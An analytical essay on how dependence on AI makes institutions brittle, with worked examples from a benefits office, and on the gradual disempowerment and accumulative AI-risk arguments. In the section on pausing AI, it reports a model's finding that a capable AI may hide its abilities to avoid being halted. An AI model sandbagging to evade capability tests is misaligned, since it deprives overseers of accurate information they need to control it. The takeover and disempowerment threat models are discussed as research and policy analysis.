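A good indicator has to change before a failure happens, so counting past outages isn't enough. It also has to distinguish lost spare capacity from removed waste. If a benefits office lets go of five people who retyped forms into a database and five caseworkers, headcount falls by ten, but only the loss of the caseworkers reduces the number of claims the office could decide during an AI outage. The indicator also has to be hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. An office can use AI to write a fifty-page plan for working without it, and can do so in an afternoon, but reading the plan won't show whether it works.

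### Drills without AI

The most direct indicator is fallback capacity, which an office can measure by switching off its AI system for a day and counting the claims it decides. If *f* is that count as a share of the claims that arrive, and the law allows *L* days for a decision, an office that starts with no backlog and takes the oldest claims first will miss its first deadline after

*T* = *L*/(1 − *f*) days.

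The 15 caseworkers at the larger benefits office can decide 150 of its 850 daily claims without AI, so *f* is 0.18. With a 30-day deadline, the office could lose its AI system for about 36 days before breaking the law. A one-day drill would leave 700 claims waiting, and the restored system would clear them in about a third of a day.

UK financial regulators already use a similar idea, requiring firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption that would not cause intolerable harm to customers or markets. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show by testing that they could stay within it. *Operational resilience* (2026), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, reports good progress but says many firms would find this hard in a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. The review doesn't count those firms, and it covers technology in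 general. No regulator seems to publish results from drills in which institutions worked without AI.

Drills overstate fallback capacity when people prepare for them. If the office announces the date a month ahead and borrows 20 former caseworkers, it will decide 350 claims and record a fallback capacity of 41%. The formula then gives 51 days, two weeks more than the office really has. A drill at one office also doesn't show what would happen if its neighbours lost the same system and needed those 20 people too.

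### Staff who can do the work unaided

A drill counts decisions but doesn't show whether they are right. To test accuracy, the office could give each caseworker past claims to decide without AI and compare the answers with decisions that senior staff have checked. The indicator is the number of caseworkers who reach a set standard. Some claims should be of an unfamiliar kind, because people can remain good at routine cases while losing adaptive capacity.

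Hospitals come closest to having a current reading, in the detection rates that the two colonoscopy studies used. Most offices have no such record.

Small samples are the main statistical problem. If 15 caseworkers each decide 20 test claims and get 90% right, the standard error for the whole group is about 1.7 percentage points. Another test a year later could reveal a fall to 80%, but not a fall to 88%. For a single caseworker the standard error is nearly 7 points, so the test is a poor way to judge individuals. Counting job titles or training certificates avoids this noise, but an office can have both without having staff who can do the work.

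### Time to switch provider

Switching time is the time from deciding to leave a provider until a replacement does the same work to the same standard. The Pentagon's seven months is one of the few public figures for AI. For outsourcing in general, the best data come from the registers that euro-area banks submit to their supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80% a year earlier. Of those, 95% (about 78% of all outsourced critical functions) were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

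These figures are for the end of 2023 and cover every kind of outsourcing, from cloud computing to cash handling. They are the banks' own judgements, and a bank that has never tried to leave a provider could be wrong in either direction.

A measured recovery time can also mislead, because a test normally involves one customer. Suppose ten offices each send 750 claims a day to the same AI supplier, and each has shown that it can move to a backup supplier within two days. The backup has room for 1,000 more claims a day, which is enough for any one office. But if the main supplier failed, the ten offices together would need room for 7,500.

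### Four vendors on one cloud

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squares of all providers' percentage shares. It ranges from near 0, for many small providers, to 10,000 for a single one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same score. Unlike Ulanowicz's measure, it gives the worst possible score to one provider that serves everybody.

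Suppose an office divides its work equally among four AI vendors. Its measured redundancy depends on whether we count the vendors or the cloud companies whose computers they use.

| What the office counts | Shares | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vendors | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2,500 | 4 |
| Clouds, if three vendors share one | 75%, 25% | 6,250 | 1.6 |
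| Clouds, if all four share one | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Whether vendors share a cloud affects how often they all fail together. Suppose each of four vendors has a fault of its own on 1% of days, each cloud fails on 0.2% of days, and all these faults are independent. The office loses about 1.2% of its service on average whether the vendors use one cloud or four. But all four vendors would be down together about once in 500 days with one cloud, compared with about once in 50 million days with four. An office that tracked only its average availability would see no difference between the two arrangements.

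Surveys can partly measure how much financial firms rely on the same AI suppliers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, while the top three cloud providers served more than 80% of firms. These figures can't be used to calculate a Herfindahl index, because a firm that sends 99% of its work to OpenAI and 1% to Google counts once for each.

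The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) provides enough data for a rough lower limit on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The top three companies accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. Three equal shares would contribute about 1,780 points to the index for cloud and 650 for models, and unequal shares would contribute more. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. On this evidence, cloud provision was more concentrated than model provision, although the survey counted how often firms named a provider rather than how much work the provider did.

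Even with perfect data, the index doesn't measure whether the other providers have spare capacity or whether the two clouds in the table rely on the same power station. An office may also not know where its vendors run their models. The ECB found that critical outsourcing contracts involved four subcontractors on average.

### Unspent maintenance budgets

The unspent share of an institution's planned maintenance budget could give early warning of a breakdown, because neglected repairs usually come first. Few companies publish this figure. If more did, it would be much easier to test Goldstein's argument that boards moved attention from maintenance to AI.

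The unspent share of the maintenance budget is also the easiest of these indicators to misread. If an office plans to spend $1 million on maintenance and spends $700,000, 30% is unspent. The next year it can budget $700,000, spend it all and report nothing unspent, without having caught up on any repairs. But if AI halves the cost of updating software, an office could leave half the budget unspent with every job done. A list of overdue jobs, with the age of each and the service that depends on it, would be more informative than the budget.

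### The gap between open and closed models

Customers can download an open-weight model and run it on computers they choose, so its developer can't switch it off. The better these models are, the more easily an institution could replace a closed model if the supplier withdrew it. One way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take the best open model's score on a set of tests and find how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched it.

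*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. For a US agency that can't use Chinese models, the relevant gap is about six months, not three.

This measure rises by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the model did not get worse over the following month. An average is steadier. In May, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026.

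The gap also depends on the task. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cybersecurity. Using slightly older open models, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

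For many institutions, a gap of this size hardly matters. If a model from a year ago could decide housing claims, today's best open model can too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models are interchangeable for tasks that would take a person less than about eight hours. The gap matters more to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest models, because six months is a long time in cybersecurity.

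But even a capable substitute takes time to put into use. Before the benefits office could use an open model, it would have to rent or buy enough computers, connect the model to its records, test it on past claims, get security approval and teach caseworkers where it tends to go wrong. The Pentagon spent most of its seven months on steps like these, even though its replacement models were already available. The office might also need to add safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test in which a leading Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the dangerous cybersecurity and biology tasks it received. If the open model runs on the same cloud as the closed one, the office gains no protection against that cloud failing.

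The office could keep a substitute ready by using it on real claims. If an open model decided 5% of the ordinary claims, or about 38 a day, staff would know its current error rate and the connections would keep working. The office would still need a contract for enough computing power to handle the rest.

### Critical slowing down

Most of these indicators require access to the inside of the institution, but ecologists have proposed a warning signal that an outsider could calculate from ordinary records. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) explains that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. Because the effects of each disturbance last longer, they run into those of the next, so the system's fluctuations grow and its state each day becomes more like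 its state the day before.

A first-order autoregressive model shows why. Let *x*ₜ be the system's distance from normal on day *t*. Then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = φ*x*ₜ + σεₜ,

where εₜ is a random shock with variance 1, σ is the typical size of shocks, and φ is the share of today's deviation that remains tomorrow. If the system recovers at rate *k* per day, φ = e^(−*k*). The correlation between one day and the next is φ, and the variance of *x* is

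σ²/(1 − φ²).

As recovery slows, *k* approaches 0 and φ approaches 1, so the variance grows without limit. Suppose random shocks to an office's backlog are typically 20 claims a day.

| φ | Return time | Typical size of fluctuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 23 claims |
| 0.8 | 4.5 days | 33 claims |
| 0.95 | 19.5 days | 64 claims |

The shocks are the same size in every row, and the office recovers from them more slowly.

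The best evidence for the signal comes from an experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

Historical cases are less reliable. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that switched to a new state by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they looked only at the systems that had switched, as researchers studying past collapses do, the standard early warning statistics gave false warnings unusually often.

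Even an accurate signal will produce many false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 institutions will fail next year, and a signal flags 8 of those 10 and a tenth of the other 990. It flags 107 institutions, of which only 8 will fail.

The signal also takes a long time to detect. The standard error of an estimate of φ from *n* days of data is roughly √[(1 − φ²)/*n*]. To distinguish a φ of 0.5 from one of 0.6 with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need two periods of about 560 working days each. That is more than four years of records, and few offices keep the same software, staff and rules for that long.

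Financial data give little support for critical slowing down as a warning sign. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European stock indexes before major crashes. They found that variability rose but found no slowing. They attribute this to stronger shocks, which can cause a crash even when a market is far from a tipping point. In the formula, σ rose while φ did not. They warn that rising variability can also give false alarms.

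Outages and sudden withdrawals of AI systems may give no such warning, because a routing error or a government order is not caused by daily fluctuations in a customer's backlog. Buying an AI system could even make the signal look better. The benefits office with AI has far more spare capacity on a normal day than the old office had, so it clears small backlogs faster, and φ falls. Its records would suggest that it had become safer, even though it had become much less able to survive losing the system.

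The signal fits gradual overload better, such as the growing backlog of reports that software maintainers have to check. But maintainers can see the backlog growing by counting the reports, without a subtle statistic.

### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have gone furthest in turning some of these indicators into rules. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information technology services. Before signing a contract, they must check whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether they would be buying several critical services from the same provider or closely connected ones. The second check is well suited to a case like an office whose four AI vendors all run on one cloud, provided that it covers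 which cloud each vendor uses.

Firms need exit plans for services that support critical functions, so that they can move to another provider or take the work back without disrupting customers. The law requires these plans to be "sufficiently tested" and contracts to include a transition period during which the old provider keeps working. A transition period would help in a dispute over price, but not if the provider went bankrupt overnight or a government ordered it to stop. A more detailed EU regulation addresses this gap by requiring tests to consider unforeseen and persistent interruptions, according to a template by the software company Orbiq, *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026).

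The EU also oversees the most important providers directly. According to the ECB (2026), this oversight has been fully operational since January 2026 and covers 19 companies. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

Britain's equivalent began later, on 13 July 2026, when regulators started overseeing the Treasury's first "critical third parties": Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). Regulators can require these companies to test how they would cope with disruptions and to report incidents. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. The first list includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, although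 a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (summarised in JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*).

It is much less clear whether anybody tests the exit plans. The ECB says some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. Slides by the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) list "outdated or untested recovery plans" among the findings of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, without saying how many firms had them. CFOtech UK's *Financial firms risk disruption by neglecting supplier exit plans* (2025) describes a survey in which almost 80% of financial firms had not checked whether their technology vendors could handle the failure of the vendors' own essential suppliers. One of the survey's two sponsors, Escode, sells protection against supplier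 failure, so it benefits from an alarming figure.

Cloud providers' certificates are not conclusive evidence either. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, a banking supervisor warned that outsiders may not test the providers as thoroughly as banks hope. The supervisor compared banks' trust in the resulting certificates to their trust in credit rating agencies before 2008.

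The Bank of England is running a better test in 2026. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* examines what would happen if a cloud provider suffered a serious disruption. Because it studies many firms together, it could reveal cases where ten customers rely on one backup. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank won't publish its findings until summer 2027.

The new rules have at least produced a count of failures. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives 3,383 major incidents at EU financial firms in 2025, about one for every five or six firms. According to the summary by the Spanish regulator CNMV, *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), almost a third involved third parties, and reporting practices differ between countries. The direct effect on customers was generally small. Such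 a count could show whether shared suppliers cause a growing proportion of incidents, but it can't show how firms would cope with a failure larger than any they have had.

### The data that nobody collects

Much less data is available outside finance. There seem to be no public statistics on how much work government offices, hospitals or ordinary companies can do with their AI systems switched off. No one publishes measured switching times for a representative group of institutions, or how many of their AI vendors depend on the same cloud or underlying model. Surveys of AI adoption count users, and even the EU's registers record contracts, but neither measures the share of each firm's decisions that one model makes.

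Some of this data would be cheap to collect. A statistics agency could ask 200 randomly chosen public offices to work without AI for one unannounced day each year. If fallback capacity varied between offices with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the agency could estimate the average to within about 4 points and detect a fall of 6 points between two years. Ambulance services and hospitals couldn't safely take part, so they would need simulated cases. The agency could also test staff at the 200 offices on unfamiliar claims and record how many of those who passed were due to retire within five years.

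The missing baseline is harder to fix because few offices measured how many claims their staff could decide by hand before they bought AI systems, and old payroll records show only how many people they employed. An office that runs its first drill in 2030 and finds a fallback capacity of 18% will know that it is vulnerable, but not whether that figure has been stable for years or was 60% the year before.

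## What brittleness implies for the gradual disempowerment argument

Brittleness can count for or against the gradual disempowerment argument. A benefits office that can decide only 18% of its claims by hand would struggle to say no to its AI supplier, because claimants would suffer first if it switched the system off. If most firms and ministries became this dependent on AI, people might lose influence over society for good, unless AI-run institutions broke down before the loss became permanent.

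### The argument, claim by claim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on six claims. It calls a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want.

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems rely on human work and thought.
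3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, for example when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

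Spare capacity affects the third claim because people who can still do the work can refuse to do it, or can switch the AI off and manage without it. It also affects the sixth, because people who have spare capacity may be able to recover lost influence.

None of the gradual disempowerment argument's six claims is about brittleness. A ministry with four AI suppliers and its own power station might never have an outage, but according to the argument it would still disempower citizens, because it would no longer need them. So evidence that AI makes institutions brittle doesn't directly support the argument.

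The first claim has critics too. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the framework assumes enough alignment to keep corrective feedback working, and that misjudging that alignment would affect every later step. Robodebt illustrates the problem, since the Australian government relied on human officials throughout and still billed people unlawfully for years. If states serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, people have less to lose, though AI could still take away what they have.

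### Refusing, striking and switching off

When the benefits office had 100 caseworkers, a strike could stop all 850 of its daily claims. A strike by the remaining 15 would stop only the 100 unusual claims, or 12%. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions in general to lose leverage this way. They make a similar point about soldiers and police, who can refuse orders as long as a government needs them. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, a coup collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.

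The office's managers have also lost leverage, because 700 claims a day would go undecided if they dropped their supplier without having a replacement. They could strengthen their position by keeping 40 more caseworkers in reserve. This would do little for the caseworkers' bargaining power, because on a normal day the AI system would decide the ordinary claims even if the reserve were on strike. Fallback capacity mainly gives leverage to whoever can decide to stop using the AI.

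*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI as two parties dividing up resources. If AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it. Each side's share depends partly on how it would fare if cooperation failed, so its fallback capacity affects how much it gets.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need 25% of them to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that the AI doesn't care about people, would be half as productive without them, and has the same bargaining power as they do. People need at least 10% of resources to keep helping it. The model then gives these results.

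| What people would lose if cooperation failed | Share of resources they get | Compared with life before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | Better off |
| Half of their former welfare | 26% | Slightly better off |
| Four-fifths of it | 22% | Worse off |

The AI needs people equally in every row. Only people's ability to manage without it changes.

People also lose leverage as the AI comes to need them less. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if

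*x* < 1 − θ + γ,

where *x* is the share of resources they need, θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without them, and γ is the fraction they could destroy if bargaining failed. If *x* is 0.25 and θ rises to 0.9, people must be able to destroy more than 15% of the AI's output. That becomes harder as the output grows, because the same damage is then a smaller fraction of it. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise with AI capability and does not prove it.

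People may gain little from an AI's dependence on them if several groups can supply the same help, because the groups will undercut one another. Caseworkers in one town have leverage only if caseworkers in the next town won't take over their claims. A union can solve this problem by bargaining for both.

People who want to slow AI down should distinguish pausing its development from withdrawing systems already in use. If laboratories stopped training more capable models tomorrow, the benefits office would keep deciding 850 claims a day with the system it has. It would need fallback capacity only if somebody withdrew that system. An institution that can't work without AI may lobby against a pause, or may need newer models to defend itself against attackers, but its dependence does not make a pause impossible.

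With a pause, the difficulty is knowing when to begin. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI may have reason to hide its ability, even if it means them well. A pause triggered only by capability tests might therefore never begin.

### Would a breakdown put people back in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst societies of the past relied on people. This reliance gave people some influence and caused systems to "eventually collapse" if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove that limit by growing food, collecting taxes and guarding rulers.

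The old limit was already weak. North Korea's government outlived a famine, and people who starve under a government gain nothing from its collapse 50 years later. Still, the prospect of eventual collapse makes permanent disempowerment harder to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently having no realistic way to restore it. Showing that people depend on AI is therefore not enough without also showing that they could never regain that influence.

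If an AI-run order breaks down while enough people can still do its work, they can take over, as caseworkers would in a long outage, and they have a chance to change the rules. Their disempowerment would have been real but temporary, so in this case brittleness counts against the sixth claim.

Brittleness makes the outcome worse if the AI-dependent order breaks down after people have lost the skills needed to replace it. They may then face hunger and disorder with nothing to put in its place. Some societies might relearn the work over many years, while others might restart the same AI systems because they had no alternative, and become dependent on them again.

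The order may also last while failing people, as in a persistent rigidity trap. That outcome fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument best, but such an order isn't brittle. An AI-run order could also last because it serves people well and corrects its mistakes, so survival alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on timing. Suppose people could take over AI-run institutions at any time in the next 20 years, but not afterwards. The annual chance of a breakdown then has a surprising effect.

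| Chance of breakdown each year | First breakdown within 20 years | First breakdown in years 21 to 100 | No breakdown in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 12% | Almost 0% |
| 2% | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 30% | 61% |

Of these three, the moderately brittle order is the most likely to fail after people have lost the ability to replace it, because the very brittle one usually fails early and the most robust one usually doesn't fail at all. If training kept people able to replace the moderately brittle order for 60 years instead of 20, its chance of failing within that period would rise from 33% to 70%.

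Frequent AI failures could keep people capable for longer. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), periodic AI failures left human capability 2.7 times as high, because people had to practise. An office whose system goes down one afternoon a month may therefore be better prepared for a supplier's bankruptcy than one whose system has never failed.

But a breakdown only gives people an opportunity to take back control, and they may lack the time, the organisation or the wish to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush emergency relief to visible collapses while human participation in the economy slowly disappears. Elections continue, and representatives approve what algorithms recommend. After an outage, such a government would probably restore the old system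 as fast as it could.

Some ways of making an institution less brittle therefore don't help against disempowerment. If the benefits office adds a second, independent AI supplier, it becomes more resilient and scores better for surviving outages, but it needs people no more than before. Adding caseworkers who can run the service by hand has the same benefits, and it also helps against disempowerment because managers can then refuse to use the AI.

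### Kasirzadeh's accumulative account

Resilience has a larger role in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The paper proposes that many smaller harms from AI could add up, weakening society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "accumulative" path with a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe.

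Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated videos have ruined public debate, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into vital networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

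Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's work as related to theirs, but they describe a different process. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, services become less reliable and then fail. In theirs, services may improve throughout, with less crime, higher tax revenue and a growing economy, while people lose the power to direct any of it. Evidence that institutions could survive ever larger shocks would count against Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, but not against gradual disempowerment. Most of the evidence on outages, shared suppliers and lost skills therefore bears more directly on Kasirzadeh's account.

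The hardest part of that account to establish is that society couldn't recover. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would last. A better reason is that a collapse in every country would leave nobody outside it to help. The Zimbabwean ranches recovered with money and institutions from outside. Without such help, whether people could rebuild would depend heavily on how many still knew how to run a power grid or a hospital without AI.

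### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as passive. Jedlička says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses, and leave out the balancing feedback that could stop or reverse the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects many paths rather than a single decline into disempowerment. Fear of advanced AI could change society enough to prevent anyone from building it.

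The objection is too strong as a description of the two papers. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider balancing feedback such as strikes, boycotts, soldiers refusing orders and revolution, but argue that AI will weaken each of these.

This is also the best reply to Jedlička. Resistance depends on leverage as well as anger, and AI may reduce leverage while it increases anger. As a rough illustration, suppose a fraction *m* of all work has passed to AI, that anger rises in proportion to *m*, and that leverage is the remaining fraction, 1 − *m*. The force of resistance is then

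*m*(1 − *m*).

It peaks at 0.25 when half the work has gone. When 90% has gone, it is 0.09, the same as at 10%. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI while studios still needed writers. A strike over the same issue would be weaker once studios could make shows without writers.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, which shares an author with *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a related reply. People who hear that workers will lose economic power often say that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they say that culture or democracy will hold it in check. Each answer is reasonable alone, but relying less on people would simultaneously weaken the ability of the economy, the state and culture to check one another.

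The reply shows that resistance may fade late in the process, but it doesn't show that people will wait that long to resist. If resistance peaks halfway through the process, people may win lasting rules then. Votes also keep their legal force when voters lose their jobs, so political resistance could last longer than the formula suggests. Jedlička concedes that governments that suppress a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they will do so again. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will act while they still have leverage.

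*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, is more optimistic about timing because a gradual problem gives people years to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of well-behaved AI. The notes also argue that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control. Their author guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its makers intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But if power were concentrated in those few dozen people, most others would still have lost their influence, and the ability to refuse work or manage without AI would matter to them for the same reasons.

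### Does competition punish slack?

Competition may force even people who want to keep spare capacity to give it up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which insist on close human oversight will fall behind, and that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, years before it does.

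*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models part of this claim. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving, but the displaced worker spends less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. With *N* firms, each bears only 1/*N* of that loss. Let *s* be the saving per job, *l* the industry's lost sales per job, and *k* how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm then automates a share (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is lower, at (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

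In the paper's illustration, *s* is 70% of a wage and *l* is 35%. If *k* equals one wage, a monopolist automates 35% of jobs, the best level for the industry. With two competing firms, each automates about 53%; with ten, each automates about 67%. All ten would earn more if they all automated less, but none gains by doing so alone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and giving workers company shares reduce the excess automation without eliminating it, while a universal basic income leaves it unchanged. Only a tax on automation that makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose eliminates it.

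Their model is stronger evidence that firms face pressure to automate than that firms which resist will disappear. If one of the ten firms stopped automating at 35%, it would give up profit worth about 5% of its original wage bill, or 2.5% of its revenue if wages were half of revenue. A supermarket with a 3% profit margin might not survive that loss, but a software company with a 25% margin would. The size of the effect is also doubtful because, in the illustration, workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is far too high for most industries, though less unreasonable for a whole economy.

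A firm can automate most of its work and still keep slack by paying some people to stay in practice. Whether this puts the firm at a competitive disadvantage depends partly on whether customers can tell that it has kept those skills. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) finds that more insurance against AI failures makes firms with preserved human skill easier to recognise in a market only if insurers inspect how people work with the AI. Without inspection, a firm that maintains its skills may look the same as a cheaper rival that has let them go.

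Other evidence is mixed. Firms with more slack have tended to do better financially, but competing firms may still underinvest in reliable supply. The pressure to cut slack is probably greatest where speed decides who wins, as in securities trading or air combat. It is much weaker in public services, because keeping extra caseworkers in a benefits office doesn't put a country at a military disadvantage. The claim that competition eliminates slack is therefore too strong as a general law. Where competition does eliminate slack, a common rule can help by holding every competitor to the same requirement, as capital rules do for banks.

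### What it would cost to preserve human capacity

The most direct proposal is protected practice, in which people regularly do part of the work without AI. Park and colleagues estimate that reserving 20% of tasks for people would preserve 92% more human capability than in their baseline simulation. That may still be too little. In their model, average human capability falls to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 when AI reaches 90% of expert performance, and 92% more than that would be only about 0.31.

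The evidence for the model is also weaker than its close fit to the data suggests. Park and colleagues fitted it to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent how much work people had handed to machines, but migration, changes in teaching and the pandemic also affected those scores. The 20% figure is a reasonable starting point for trials rather than a safe minimum.

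If the benefits office reserved 20% of ordinary claims for caseworkers, they would decide another 150 a day by hand, which would take 15 more caseworkers. The office would employ 30 people, down from the original 100, so it would save 70 salaries instead of 85. Its fallback capacity would rise from 18% to 35%, and it could lose its AI for about 46 days before missing its 30-day deadline, up from 36. Striking would give the caseworkers hardly any more leverage than before, because the AI system has enough spare capacity to process the extra claims.

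The law already requires people in some professions to practise. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. These rules set a minimum amount of practice, which is easier to measure than skill. In 2016 government auditors found that the US aviation regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying by hand.

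Gan and Gan also show why an organisation may neglect practice as its AI improves. In their illustration, an organisation uses an automated checker to find errors. While the checker works, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the worst. But human skill adds less to a good checker, so the organisation with the best one stops routine practice. When the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the organisation with the worst checker.

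A rule could require every organisation to keep enough skill to catch at least half of errors during a failure. In the illustration, this adds nothing to the total cost of practice and errors with the less accurate checkers, because organisations already keep that much skill. With the most accurate one, it adds about 15%. Organisations also have to start training before a failure happens. If skills fade by 10% per period and new training needs four periods to take effect, an organisation must begin with about 37% more skill than it needs. These numbers come from a model, but any organisation can measure how fast its own staff forget and how long training takes.

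Mandatory fallback would go further by requiring institutions to keep working without AI for a set time. The benefits office would need 43 caseworkers to get through a 60-day outage without missing its deadline, and it would still save 57 of its original 100 salaries. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback that exists only on paper is "fictional", and that a real one needs people who are present, competent and practise regularly.

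Each proposal addresses a different step in the disempowerment argument.

| Proposal | Main cost | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected practice | 15 more caseworkers at the benefits office | People keep skills they would need to replace AI | Workers still have little power to strike |
| Mandatory fallback, with drills | 28 more caseworkers and some disruption | Institutions can refuse or withdraw AI, and domestic rivals bear the same cost | Foreign rivals may have no such rule |
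| Insurance with inspections | Fees for inspectors | Customers can recognise firms that keep human skills | Monopolies and public offices have less to gain |
| Tax on automation | Some forgone savings | Competing firms automate less | Remaining staff may still lose their skills |

None of these proposals makes an AI-run economy need people again. Protected practice keeps people able to step in, but Kulveit and colleagues' second claim is that institutions serve people partly because they can't run without them. They also describe limits on AI's influence as "stopgaps", because companies and states will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs.

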